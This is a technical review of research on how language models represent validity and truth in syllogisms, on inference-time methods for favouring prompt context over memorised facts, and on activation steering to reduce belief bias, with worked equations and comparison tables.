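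Ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters performed two tasks. In the first, each model labeled syllogisms "valid" or "invalid". In the second, it labeled single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", "true" or "false". These statements were the 1,056 different conclusions offered as options in the syllogism dataset.

At each layer, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last position before the answer. They averaged these activations separately for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

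$$v_{\text{valid}} = \mu_{\text{"valid"}} - \mu_{\text{"invalid"}}, \qquad v_{\text{true}} = \mu_{\text{"true"}} - \mu_{\text{"false"}}.$$

They sorted the examples by the model's answers, correct or not, to capture what the model treats as valid. If the model accepted an invalid argument, that argument went into the "valid" average.

To test whether a direction affects the answers, they used it as a steering vector at the layer it came from. They added it when the model had answered "invalid" or "false" and subtracted it when the model had answered "valid" or "true", so it always pushed against the original answer. Steering power measures how often this works:

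$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{\text{number of answers that flip}}{\text{number of examples}}.$$

Steering power for both directions was close to 0 in early layers and close to 1 in late layers, with or without a chain of thought.

### How much the directions overlap

The researchers compared the two directions in the layers where steering power was above 0.75, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the model and prompt style. (A figure caption gives 0.53 as the lower end.) These values correspond to angles of about 50 to 61 degrees. The two directions are far from identical, but the overlap is large for a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular.

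Two other tasks served as controls. One was to decide whether a word such as "pines" names a broader or narrower category than another word, using the same vocabulary as the syllogisms. The other was to decide whether a request was harmful or harmless. The cosines between the directions for these tasks and the validity direction were 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. A shared vocabulary or a choice between two answers therefore doesn't produce an overlap as large as the one between validity and truth.

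Cosine similarity is only a rough measure of whether a model uses two directions in the same way. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the others. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred. A version that gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary explained 98%:

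$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. Differences along dimensions that barely vary can lower the ordinary cosine without affecting any judgment, so 0.48 to 0.64 may understate the overlap that matters.

There may also be no single direction for truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the direction changes with the layer, the task and the instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified negated sentences backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly only in later layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues found their truth direction using statements about ten small sets of categories, and other kinds of statement might give a different one.

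### Changing one judgment with the other's direction

Adding or subtracting the truth direction during the validity task also flipped the models' judgments of validity, and the validity direction flipped their judgments of truth. This cross-steering worked only in some of the late layers. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where steering power exceeded 0.75, while Qwen3-4B reached about 0.5. Cross-steering worked in fewer layers of Qwen3-14B than of Qwen2.5-32B, which is more biased.

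A simple calculation shows how this result relates to the cosines. Adding $v_{\text{true}}$ moves an activation along the validity direction by

$$\cos\theta \cdot \frac{\lVert v_{\text{true}}\rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{valid}}\rVert}$$

of the distance between the "invalid" and "valid" averages, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. If the vectors are equally long and the cosine is 0.6, an average "invalid" example moves 60% of the way, past the midpoint. With a cosine of 0.13, it would move only 13% of the way. So cross-steering is roughly what we would expect from the overlap. What it adds is evidence that later layers respond to the shared part when they produce an answer.

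The steering experiment doesn't show that this happens when a model reads an ordinary syllogism. The steering vector is the full difference in activations between "true" and "false" answers in a task that asks about truth. A believable conclusion may move the activations much less when the question is about validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report a comparison of believable and unbelievable arguments of the same form, which would measure that movement.

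### Does the overlap come from answering "yes"?

"Valid" and "true" are both positive answers, and the researchers read the activations just before the model answered. Part of the overlap could therefore come from the model preparing a positive answer, whether about validity or truth.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, measured how much of a judgment direction concerns the answer. They gave models the same inputs with different instructions, such as answering "Yes" or "No", answering "A" or "B", or saying whether something was incorrect instead of correct. The activations changed with the instructions mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which accounted for about half (0.507) of the squared length of the direction that separated correct from incorrect answers.

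The effect was large in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to judging validity. Jang and colleagues fitted a direction using the ordinary question. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.866 on that question but only 0.504 when they negated the question, so that "yes" meant the sentence did not follow. After they removed the part associated with answering, it scored 0.827.

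This interference appears late in the network. On questions about whether an answer was correct, negation barely changed the score halfway through the layers (0.783 with negation, 0.786 without). At 90% of the depth, it lowered the score from 0.813 to 0.632. Bertolazzi and colleagues also worked in late layers, and the two studies share several Qwen2.5 models.

If the same answering component made up half the squared length of both the validity and truth directions, and the remaining halves were unrelated, the cosine between the directions would be about 0.5, near the lower end of what Bertolazzi and colleagues found. The answering component probably contributes less than that, because answering involves several directions and the two tasks might not use them in the same way.

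The controls only partly address this possibility. The answers in the category task, "hypernym" and "hyponym", don't correspond to approval and disapproval. In the other control, the prompt told the model to say "harmful" if the condition held and "harmless" otherwise, so the "harmless" direction points toward the answer given when the condition fails. Neither control tests another pair of words that both confirm what the question asks, as "valid" and "true" do.

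There is some evidence that the representations overlap even when the model is not about to give a verdict. Ying and colleagues took activations from the statements themselves and found that probes trained on logical truths worked well on facts about the world, and vice versa. But their logical truths were statements such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", which are also true, so the result doesn't show what happens when an argument is valid and its conclusion is false.

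### Does more overlap mean more bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether models with more similar directions also had higher content effect scores. They used ten models, two prompt styles and three wordings of each, which gives 60 combinations. They dropped three in which a small model answered directly although the prompt asked for reasoning. The remaining 57 went into a regression with a separate baseline for each model:

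$$\text{content effect} = -0.260 + 0.557 \times \text{similarity} + 0.188 \times \text{answer only},$$

where the last term applies when the model writes no reasoning. The slope for similarity was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.100 to 1.014. At a similarity of 0.6, the formula predicts a score of 0.26 without written reasoning and 0.07 with it. Raising similarity by 0.1 adds about 0.06, so the style of prompt matters much more than any plausible difference in overlap.

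The correlation may also arise partly because bias increases the measured overlap, since the researchers used the models' own answers as labels. A biased model accepts more arguments with believable conclusions, so more of them go into its "valid" average. In Qwen2.5-32B's answer-only results, about 67% of the arguments it called valid had believable conclusions, against 38% of those it called invalid. If the activations record believability at all, subtracting the "invalid" average from the "valid" one puts some of that information into the validity direction. A more biased model would then appear to have more overlap, whatever the cause of its bias.

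This can't be the main source of the overlap, because the overlap persists when the bias nearly disappears. With a chain of thought, the corresponding shares in Qwen2.5-32B are 53% and 49%, yet the two directions remain similar. Across all the models, chain of thought significantly reduced the content effect, but the similarity between the directions did not differ significantly between the two prompt styles (p = 0.625). With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a model can have a large overlap and very little bias, so the overlap alone cannot determine how biased the model is.

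Without written reasoning, the activations for many examples lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", even in late layers. With written reasoning, the two groups were further apart and few examples were near the boundary. This suggests that written reasoning also makes a believable conclusion less likely to change the verdict, because a small push changes only borderline verdicts.

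Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. They did not test this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, make the conjecture somewhat more plausible. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, because doing so helped it predict what came next. But it did not have to judge arguments. A proper test would be to train small models on texts that differ only in how often valid arguments have false premises, then compare the directions for validity and truth.

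### When no premise is false

The overlap between representations of validity and truth could explain a kind of belief bias that research on conflicts between memory and the prompt doesn't cover. The argument from "No dogs are cats" and "No canines are cats" to "Some dogs are canines" is invalid, but its premises and conclusion are all true, so they don't conflict with the model's memorized knowledge. A model can therefore wrongly accept the argument without relying on a false fact or ignoring a premise.

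The model misjudges whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Relying more heavily on the premises doesn't help, because they don't settle whether the conclusion is true. The model's belief conflicts with a judgment about the argument's logical form rather than with a stated fact, and the model has that judgment only if it has worked it out.

When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it judged 32.5% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions to be valid, but only 2% of those with unbelievable conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report how many of these arguments had true premises, so we can't tell how large the gap is when the premises are true.

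A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion must have at least one false premise. Whether a model represents that premise as true can affect whether it represents the conclusion as true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found such an effect in Llama2-13b. When they moved the activations of true premises toward "false", the probability that a probe assigned to a conclusion those premises supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points. Irrelevant premises also affected the probe. In Llama2-7b, with probes trained on statements without any premises, an unrelated premise typically had about as large an effect as a relevant one. A model's estimate of whether a conclusion is true therefore depends partly on surrounding text that is logically irrelevant to it.

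### What each account predicts

One account of belief bias is competition, in which belief and logic come from different components and the stronger one determines the model's answer. The shared-representation account is that believing the conclusion and judging the argument valid move the activations in a similar direction, so later layers don't fully distinguish them.

The two are compatible, because every component adds its output to the same residual stream. A simple way to combine them is to write the score for "valid" as

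$$s = f + \rho\, b,$$

where $f$ is the evidence from the argument's form, $b$ is the model's belief in the conclusion, and $\rho$ is how much that belief counts toward validity. Competition is then about the relative sizes of $f$ and $\rho b$, and the overlap explains why $\rho$ is greater than zero. Take an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and let $b = 3$ and $\rho = 0.5$. If the model has only weak evidence that the form is invalid ($f = -1$), the score is 0.5 and it accepts the argument. If writing out its reasoning strengthens that evidence to $f = -4$, the score is −2.5 and it rejects the argument, although $\rho$ hasn't changed. This would explain how chain of thought can remove most of the bias and leave the overlap intact.

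If shared representation were the only cause of belief bias, a believable conclusion should raise the score by the same amount whether or not the argument is valid. If conflict with the premises also matters, the increase should be larger for valid arguments, because a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion must have a false premise.

Accuracy can mislead here because a model that already rejects nearly all invalid arguments has little room to change, a problem that log-odds correct for. In Qwen3-14B's answer-only results, a believable conclusion raised the log-odds of accepting an argument by about 3.2 when it was valid and 1.2 when it was invalid. The effect was larger for valid arguments in all ten models. The difference in any one model may be due to chance, and the models' results aren't independent because they all judged the same syllogisms. Still, the consistency across models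 suggests that false premises contribute to the bias.

If models represent validity and truth in nearly the same way, the reverse effect should also occur, and a valid argument should make a model more likely to judge its conclusion true. Steering with the validity direction did change judgments of truth, but the models saw those statements without any argument. Researchers could test the prediction by showing a model a false statement after a valid argument for it and after an invalid one, and asking each time whether the statement is true in the real world. If belief bias comes from competition between memory and a judgment of form, there is no particular reason to expect the answers to differ.

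If belief merely outweighs a correct judgment about form, a model that wrongly accepts an invalid argument should still have some trace of "invalid" in its activations. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, looked for such a trace in math solutions with flawed reasoning but a correct final answer. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe distinguished sound from flawed solutions with about 89% accuracy when the model had graded them correctly. Accuracy was near chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted, even for a probe whose training data included such cases.

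The final answer helped cause these errors. When the researchers replaced its activations with those of a wrong number, more than half of the verdicts flipped in each of four open models. This resembles belief bias, since a correct answer leads the model to accept bad reasoning. But the missing trace could mean either that the correct answer changed the model's representation of the reasoning or that the model never detected the flaw.

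### An experiment that could separate them

Poddar and colleagues made versions of syllogisms with nonsense words like "blargs" and "zimons", so a model has no beliefs about the things they describe. Researchers could use these syllogisms to find a direction for validity, with correct verdicts as labels and with "yes" meaning "valid" in half the prompts and "invalid" in the other half. Neither belief nor the choice of answer word could then contribute much to the direction. If it still overlapped with a truth direction found with answer words balanced in the same way, the model would represent validity and truth similarly.

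Researchers could then apply the validity direction to real-word arguments of the same forms, varying separately whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion is believable. If "invalid" can be read from the middle layers for arguments that the model goes on to accept, that would show that the model detected the invalid form and that belief changed its answer in later layers. If "invalid" can be read for nonsense versions of the arguments but never for the real-word versions, then the believable content has interfered with the judgment of validity itself.

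Finally, researchers could identify the components that move activations toward "true" when a conclusion is believable and remove their contribution during the validity task. If those components play no part in judging logical form, the model should accept fewer invalid arguments with believable conclusions and do just as well on nonsense syllogisms. If they do, accuracy on nonsense syllogisms should fall too.

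## Shifting models from memorized facts toward stated ones at inference time

People often want a model to answer from the prompt, for example when they give it a document newer than its training data. Researchers can make this more likely while the model runs by changing the final token scores, changing particular attention heads, or editing the residual stream.

### Comparing predictions with and without the context

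Context-aware decoding (CAD) changes only the final scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, have the model score each possible next word twice, once with the context $c$ (such as a passage) and the question $q$, and once with the question alone. They then exaggerate the difference:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c, q) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid q).$$

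Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the experiments on conflicting facts. Suppose a model reads that the capital of Poland is London and then has to name the capital. The logits in this example are invented.

| | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the false statement | 6 | 5 |
| Logit without it | 7 | 1 |
| CAD score with $\alpha = 1$ | 2 × 6 − 7 = 5 | 2 × 5 − 1 = 9 |

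Without CAD, "Warsaw" is 2.7 times as probable as "London". The false statement raised the logit of "London" by 4 and lowered that of "Warsaw" by 1. CAD applies the same changes a second time, which makes "London" about 55 times as probable as "Warsaw".

Context-aware decoding (CAD) raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, where each passage contains a substituted name. It also raised the model's accuracy from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap, which asks for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". The 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, which Google trained to follow instructions, already scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without CAD and gained only 4 points with it. It lost 3 points on the original passages, which had no swapped names.

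More generally, context-aware decoding (CAD) can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B reads a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" and has to say who plays Zooey. It answers correctly with ordinary decoding but answers "Zooey Rice" with CAD. The actress's name probably already scored high because of the model's memorized knowledge, so the passage raised its score only a little. The passage raised the score of the character's name much more, and CAD gives a larger boost to answers whose scores rise more.

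Lee and colleagues also noticed that CAD's comparison changes two things at once. Removing the passage means rewriting the instruction to use it. Their own method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), has a separate comparison prompt for each. One reverses the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from another question. If $\ell$ is a word's log-probability with the real prompt, and $\ell_I$ and $\ell_P$ are its log-probabilities with the changed instruction and the changed passage, the new score is

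$$s = \ell + 1.0\,(\ell - \ell_I) + 0.5\,(\ell - \ell_P).$$

The instruction can have the larger weight because it matters mostly when the passage conflicts with memory. When the two agree, both instructions call for the same answer, so the first difference tends to be small.

The next table compares the methods on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It shows the change in average score, in points, relative to ordinary sampling. AdaCAD is a version of CAD that adjusts $\alpha$ according to how much the two predictions differ.

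| | Passages that contradict memory | Passages that state the true fact |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Changed instruction only | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Changed passage only | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| FCD | +7.2 | +0.8 |

CAD's loss on true passages reached 6.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Another variant, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), is designed to prevent such losses, but in this comparison it beat ordinary sampling by only about 0.2 points averaged over both kinds of passage, compared with 4.0 for FCD.

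FCD takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling because it processes three prompts, while CAD processes two. Neither method requires finding components for a particular kind of fact. With the same settings, FCD gained 7.1 points on another dataset of false passages, and CAD gained 3.5. A firmer instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge takes almost no extra time, but it added only 3.4 points on NQ-Swap. Combining FCD with that instruction added another 6.5 points.

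We know less about fluency, because most tests of the methods below use answers of only a few words, where a loss of fluency would be hard to notice. CAD made news summaries more similar to human-written ones, which suggests that it doesn't badly damage longer text. All the methods in the table shortened the full-sentence answers that Mistral-7B tends to give.

### Removing attention heads

PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing) builds on the path-patching scores that Jin and colleagues used to find memory heads and context heads. To make a model favor stated answers, they follow three steps:

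1. Score every head by how much it helps the stated answer beat the memorized one, using questions about capitals.
2. Rank the heads and select the few percent with the most negative scores.
3. Set the output of those heads to zero whenever the model runs.

They chose the percentage using 200 development examples, and 5% usually worked well. Once the heads are chosen, the model takes no longer to run than before.

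The table gives the share of stated answers on false-capital prompts, averaged over eight models from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA2-13B.

| | Stated answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 50.3 |
| CAD | 77.7 |
| Instruction to use the context | 85.3 |
| PH3 | 88.8 |
| PH3 with the instruction | 98.4 |

PH3 did only slightly better than a one-sentence instruction, but the models don't seem to have understood that instruction very well. When Jin and colleagues told them to do the opposite, to answer from memory and ignore the context, the models gave the answer stated in the context 76.9% of the time, far more often than with no instruction. Most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the extra sentence may have encouraged them to copy from the context regardless of its meaning.

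The heads chosen using capitals also increased the share of stated answers about official languages, countries and continents in 23 of 24 combinations of model and type of fact. The exception was OPT-1.3B on continents, where stated answers fell from 80.8% to 44.1% and more than half of the model's answers were neither the stated nor the memorized one.

Pruning 3% of the heads raised the recall of correct answers by an average of 4.8 points across three models on ordinary questions with five retrieved passages. The instruction alone added 2.4 points, and combining it with pruning added 6.2. Pruning 5% added only 2.6 points, so the percentage that works on false capitals can be too high for a more realistic task.

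Jin and colleagues did not test what other abilities the pruned heads support. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* gives some indication, although it pruned heads to favor memory. On plain questions with no false statement, pruning lowered Gemma-2b's accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2%, and from 73.0% to 33.3% on questions about book authors. LLaMA2-7B lost about 2 points, and LLaMA3-8B gained 2.

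### Running the model twice

Li, Chen and Tong had found that some heads favor memory in one prompt and context in another, and that removing several heads can undo the benefit of removing a few. Their method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), tries to deal with both problems:

1. On a small set of examples (four in the main experiments), strengthen and weaken each head in turn and record how the probability of the desired answer changes.
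2. Discard heads that don't help consistently across the kinds of conflict tested. From the rest, keep the best five or ten to strengthen and the best five or ten to weaken.
3. Run the model normally on the new prompt and save the output of each selected head.
4. Run it again, adding a positive multiple of the saved output to the heads that need strengthening and a negative multiple to those that need weakening.

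The first run matters because weakening an early head can change which answer a late head supports. Suppose a late head normally adds 3 to the score of "London" but adds 2 to "Warsaw" once an early head is weaker. Removing the late head as well would lose that 2. JuICE instead subtracts the head's saved output from its new one, which lowers the score of "London" by 3 and keeps the 2 added to "Warsaw". Pushing the model toward the prompt works the same way, with the two answers swapped.

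The table gives accuracy on tasks where the model should follow the prompt over memorized knowledge, averaged over six models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. The last column covers NQ-Swap and all four MemoTrap tasks. In this comparison, PH3 used 200 examples to choose attention heads, far more than JuICE did.

| | NQ-Swap | Proverb endings | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 22.3 | 27.9 | 41.7 |
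| Instruction | 26.5 | 28.1 | 42.8 |
| CAD | 40.1 | 32.4 | 46.8 |
| PH3 | 31.7 | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| JuICE's heads, one run | 26.0 | 38.7 | 50.3 |
| JuICE | 35.6 | 66.5 | 59.7 |

The second run clearly helps. But much of JuICE's lead comes from proverb endings, the task that Li, Chen and Tong used to choose the heads. On NQ-Swap, CAD did better on average, although JuICE narrowly or clearly beat it in three of the six models. (For one model, the published CAD results on the four MemoTrap tasks are identical to those for the instruction, which may be a copying error.)

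Transfer was better in the opposite direction, toward memorized facts. With heads chosen only on capitals, JuICE raised Gemma-2b's rate of true answers about company headquarters from 0.7% to 60.0% on prompts that began with a one-line false statement. The model's average accuracy on plain questions rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.1%, so JuICE avoided the damage that pruning did to the same model. JuICE does require a second run and enough memory to store the saved outputs.

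### Setting a single direction

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for one direction in the residual stream, rather than many heads, that determines whether a model answers from the context or from memory. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to switch between the two on request, using 2,048 examples, each with a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. In testing, the model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under both instructions, so always copying from the passage would score zero.

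The researchers then used activation patching to find where the instruction took effect. When they copied the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, the model switched answers. The stated answer became likely only after layer 24, so the model seems to choose which source to use before it retrieves the answer.

They next trained a direction $u$, of length 1, at layer 16. The training objective was that exchanging only the part of the stream along $u$ between two runs should exchange their answers. To steer the model without any written instruction, they set that part to a fixed value:

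$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + k\,u,$$

where $k$ is 6 for the prompt and −6 for memory. If the stream's value along $u$ is −2, for example, steering toward the prompt adds $8u$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged.

This got 83% of the question pairs right, compared with 95% for the same fine-tuned model with written instructions. The direction also worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the fine-tuning, where it got 73% right and clearly beat written instructions. In the base model, it got 0% without worked examples but did very well with ten. It was relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, but each model family needed its own direction.

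The main dataset covers 23 types of fact, so the direction is less likely to be specific to geography than an attention head found using capital cities. Steering with the direction adds almost no running time, although finding it required fine-tuning a model. All three datasets contain conflicts, so we can't tell from the results whether steering toward the prompt would damage answers when the passage is true, as CAD does.

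### Editing sparse features

Changing an activation along one direction in the residual stream can affect many kinds of information at once. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) try to make a more selective change using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild an activation from a few features chosen from a much larger collection. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning.

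Their method, SpARE, starts with questions whose passages contradict the model's memory. The researchers group these by whether the model used the passage or its memory, and select the features that best predict which one it used. Passage features are stronger when the model uses the passage, and memory features are stronger when it uses its memory. The researchers compute each feature's average strength within its own group. To steer the model toward the passage, they raise any passage feature that is below its average to that average, and subtract each memory feature's average from its current strength, stopping at zero. If a passage feature averages 5 and currently has a strength of 2, they add 3. If a memory feature averages 4 and has a strength of 6, they subtract 4. A multiplier then scales the whole change.

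They add this change to the original activation at the last position of the prompt. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's edited version reduced accuracy to nearly zero, because the autoencoder loses information when it rebuilds the activation.

In Llama3-8B, SpARE edited layers 13 to 16. Earlier probes had detected conflicts best at layer 14 of this model, and the direction that Minder's group found is at layer 16 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Three different methods therefore identified about the same part of the network. In Gemma2-9B, SpARE edited six later layers, using fewer than 0.05% of their features.

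Zhao and colleagues report that SpARE beat other methods of editing activations by 10%, contrastive methods such as CAD by 15%, and worked examples in the prompt by 7%. These figures come from question answering with conflicting passages and cover steering toward memory as well as toward the prompt. SpARE needs a sparse autoencoder for each model. Public ones existed for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, but the researchers had to train their own for Llama2-7B.

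### Copying an answer and using a premise

In most of these tests, the desired answer is a word or name in the prompt, so a method can succeed by making the model copy more. CAD would strengthen even words that are unrelated to the question and give the model no premise to accept. Niu and colleagues found that mentioning a random word raised its logit by about 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, and CAD with $\alpha = 1$ would double that increase.

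Minder and colleagues' arithmetic problems are a better test. In one, the prompt says that 5 = 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2. The memorized answer is 3, but a model that uses the premise should get (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The fine-tuned model did much worse on arithmetic than on the kind of passage it was trained on. Both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the prompt gave the final result, as in (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it changed only an intermediate step, as in 5 + 1 = 8. Steering still did about as well as written instructions, or better, on the arithmetic task. The direction therefore has some influence when the model must calculate with a premise, but it doesn't give the model the ability to calculate.

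With syllogisms, copying can't supply the verdict at all. We can see what CAD might do using the simple score for "valid" from the previous section, $s = f + \rho b$, which adds the evidence about form to the influence of belief. If removing the premises leaves only the belief term, CAD gives

$$(1+\alpha)(f + \rho b) - \alpha \rho b = (1+\alpha)f + \rho b.$$

For example, an invalid argument with a believable conclusion might have $\rho b = 1.5$, with $\alpha = 1$ at first. If the model has weak but correct evidence about the form ($f = -1$), raising $\alpha$ to 2 lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model now rejects the argument. If it has misjudged the form ($f = 1$), the same change raises the score from 2.5 to 3.5, and the model accepts the invalid argument with more confidence.

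## Steering models toward logical form

Several groups have tried to steer a model's judgments of validity directly, by changing the residual stream while the model processes a syllogism, rather than by making it rely more on its prompt. A good method should make the model reject more invalid arguments with believable conclusions and accept more valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, without causing new errors elsewhere.

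### Less bias without better logic

Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found that the directions for validity and truth overlap, also built a vector to pull the two judgments apart. They averaged a model's activations over all the syllogisms in the validity task, averaged them over all the statements in the truth task, and took the difference:

$$v = \mu_{\text{validity task}} - \mu_{\text{truth task}}.$$

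Each average mixes positive and negative answers, so the vector distinguishes the two tasks but contains little information about which arguments are valid. The researchers multiplied the vector by 1.5 and added it at a single layer while the model answered without written reasoning.

In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect score fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy only moved from 81.62% to 82.21%. We can work out where the errors went. If $A$ is the average accuracy over the four combinations of validity and believability, then

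$$A_{\text{agree}} = A + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{CE}, \qquad A_{\text{conflict}} = A - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{CE},$$

where the two terms are the accuracy when belief and logic agree and when they conflict. The table gives these as percentages.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.0 | 64.2 |
| Debiasing vector | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| Chain of thought | 99.3 | 89.9 |

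The vector raised accuracy by about 14 points on the arguments where belief misleads the model and lowered it by about 13 on those where belief helps, so it mostly redistributed the errors. Chain of thought left a similar amount of bias (0.095) but far fewer errors of either kind.

After steering, Qwen3-14B's content effect score fell from 0.213 to 0.043. Its published accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second figure may be a copying error, because it is also the average of the model's four chain-of-thought accuracies in another table. We therefore can't rely on it as evidence that the model's logic improved.

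### A vector from right and wrong answers

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the model's mistakes to build a vector. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling logical templates with nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion is "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions."

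To choose the layers, they trained linear probes to predict whether an argument was valid and whether it was plausible. Both kinds of probe worked best in the third quarter of the network, so the researchers steered there, at the last position of the prompt. They ran each model on 2,400 training examples, averaged the activations that led to correct and incorrect verdicts, and computed

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\Delta.$$

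They tried values of $\alpha$ from −3 to 3 on 2,400 test examples. The table shows the results for the best value when the prompt had no worked examples.

| | Best $\alpha$ | Accuracy (%) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.9 | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.8 | 73.3 → 74.1 | 32.4 → 20.8 |
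| Gemma-2-9B | 0.6 | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 75.7 → 77.8 | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.5 | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |

Steering helped six of the eight models by this standard, which treats the highest ratio of accuracy to bias as best. The standard is a poor one because a model that guesses at random would have an enormous ratio, since its bias is close to zero. Gemma-2-9B's ratio more than quadrupled even though its accuracy fell. Valentino and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of examples for choosing $\alpha$, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

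Their bias score differs from Bertolazzi and colleagues' content effect score. A model that always answers "valid" scores 50 on it, as it would on the SemEval competition's score, so Llama-3.2-1B's starting score of 44 could come partly from a general preference for one verdict. By the written definition 50 is also the maximum, but one model given worked examples scored 65.1, so the actual calculation may have been different.

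The signs of $\alpha$ also suggest that the vector works largely by changing how readily a model says "valid". Valentino and colleagues found that negative values generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones. In two models, the best setting was negative, which moved activations away from those that had led to correct answers.

Such a change can remove the measured bias without reducing the influence of belief. In an invented example, a model outputs "valid" when its score is above zero. A valid form contributes 2 to the score and an invalid one −2, while a believable conclusion contributes 1 and an unbelievable one −1. The model's general tendency to accept arguments too readily adds 1.5 to every score.

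| | Score before steering | Score after steering by −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 4.5 | 3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 2.5 | 1 |
| Invalid, believable | 0.5 (wrong) | −1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | −1.5 | −3 |

Before steering, the model wrongly accepts the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and its content effect score is 0.5. Afterwards, all four verdicts are right and the content effect score is 0. But believability still shifts each argument's score by 2, and the model's evidence about form is the same as before. The bias would return on harder arguments, where the evidence about form is weaker.

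### Choosing the direction for each argument

A fixed vector pushes every argument the same way, so it can't help a model that makes both kinds of mistake. Valentino and colleagues therefore let the direction depend on the argument. Their method K-CAST has three steps:

1. Store the model's activation for each training argument, together with the argument's true validity.
2. For a new argument, find the stored activations most similar to its own and see whether most of them came from valid or invalid arguments.
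3. Steer toward "valid" or "invalid" accordingly.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which the fixed vector had not helped, K-CAST raised accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and lowered the bias score from 17.5 to 4.0. A simpler version, CAST, compares the new activation with one average for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. It raised accuracy to only 81.0% and lowered the bias score to only 15.7. In Qwen2.5-3B, K-CAST lowered the bias score from 7.1 to 5.2 and left accuracy unchanged.

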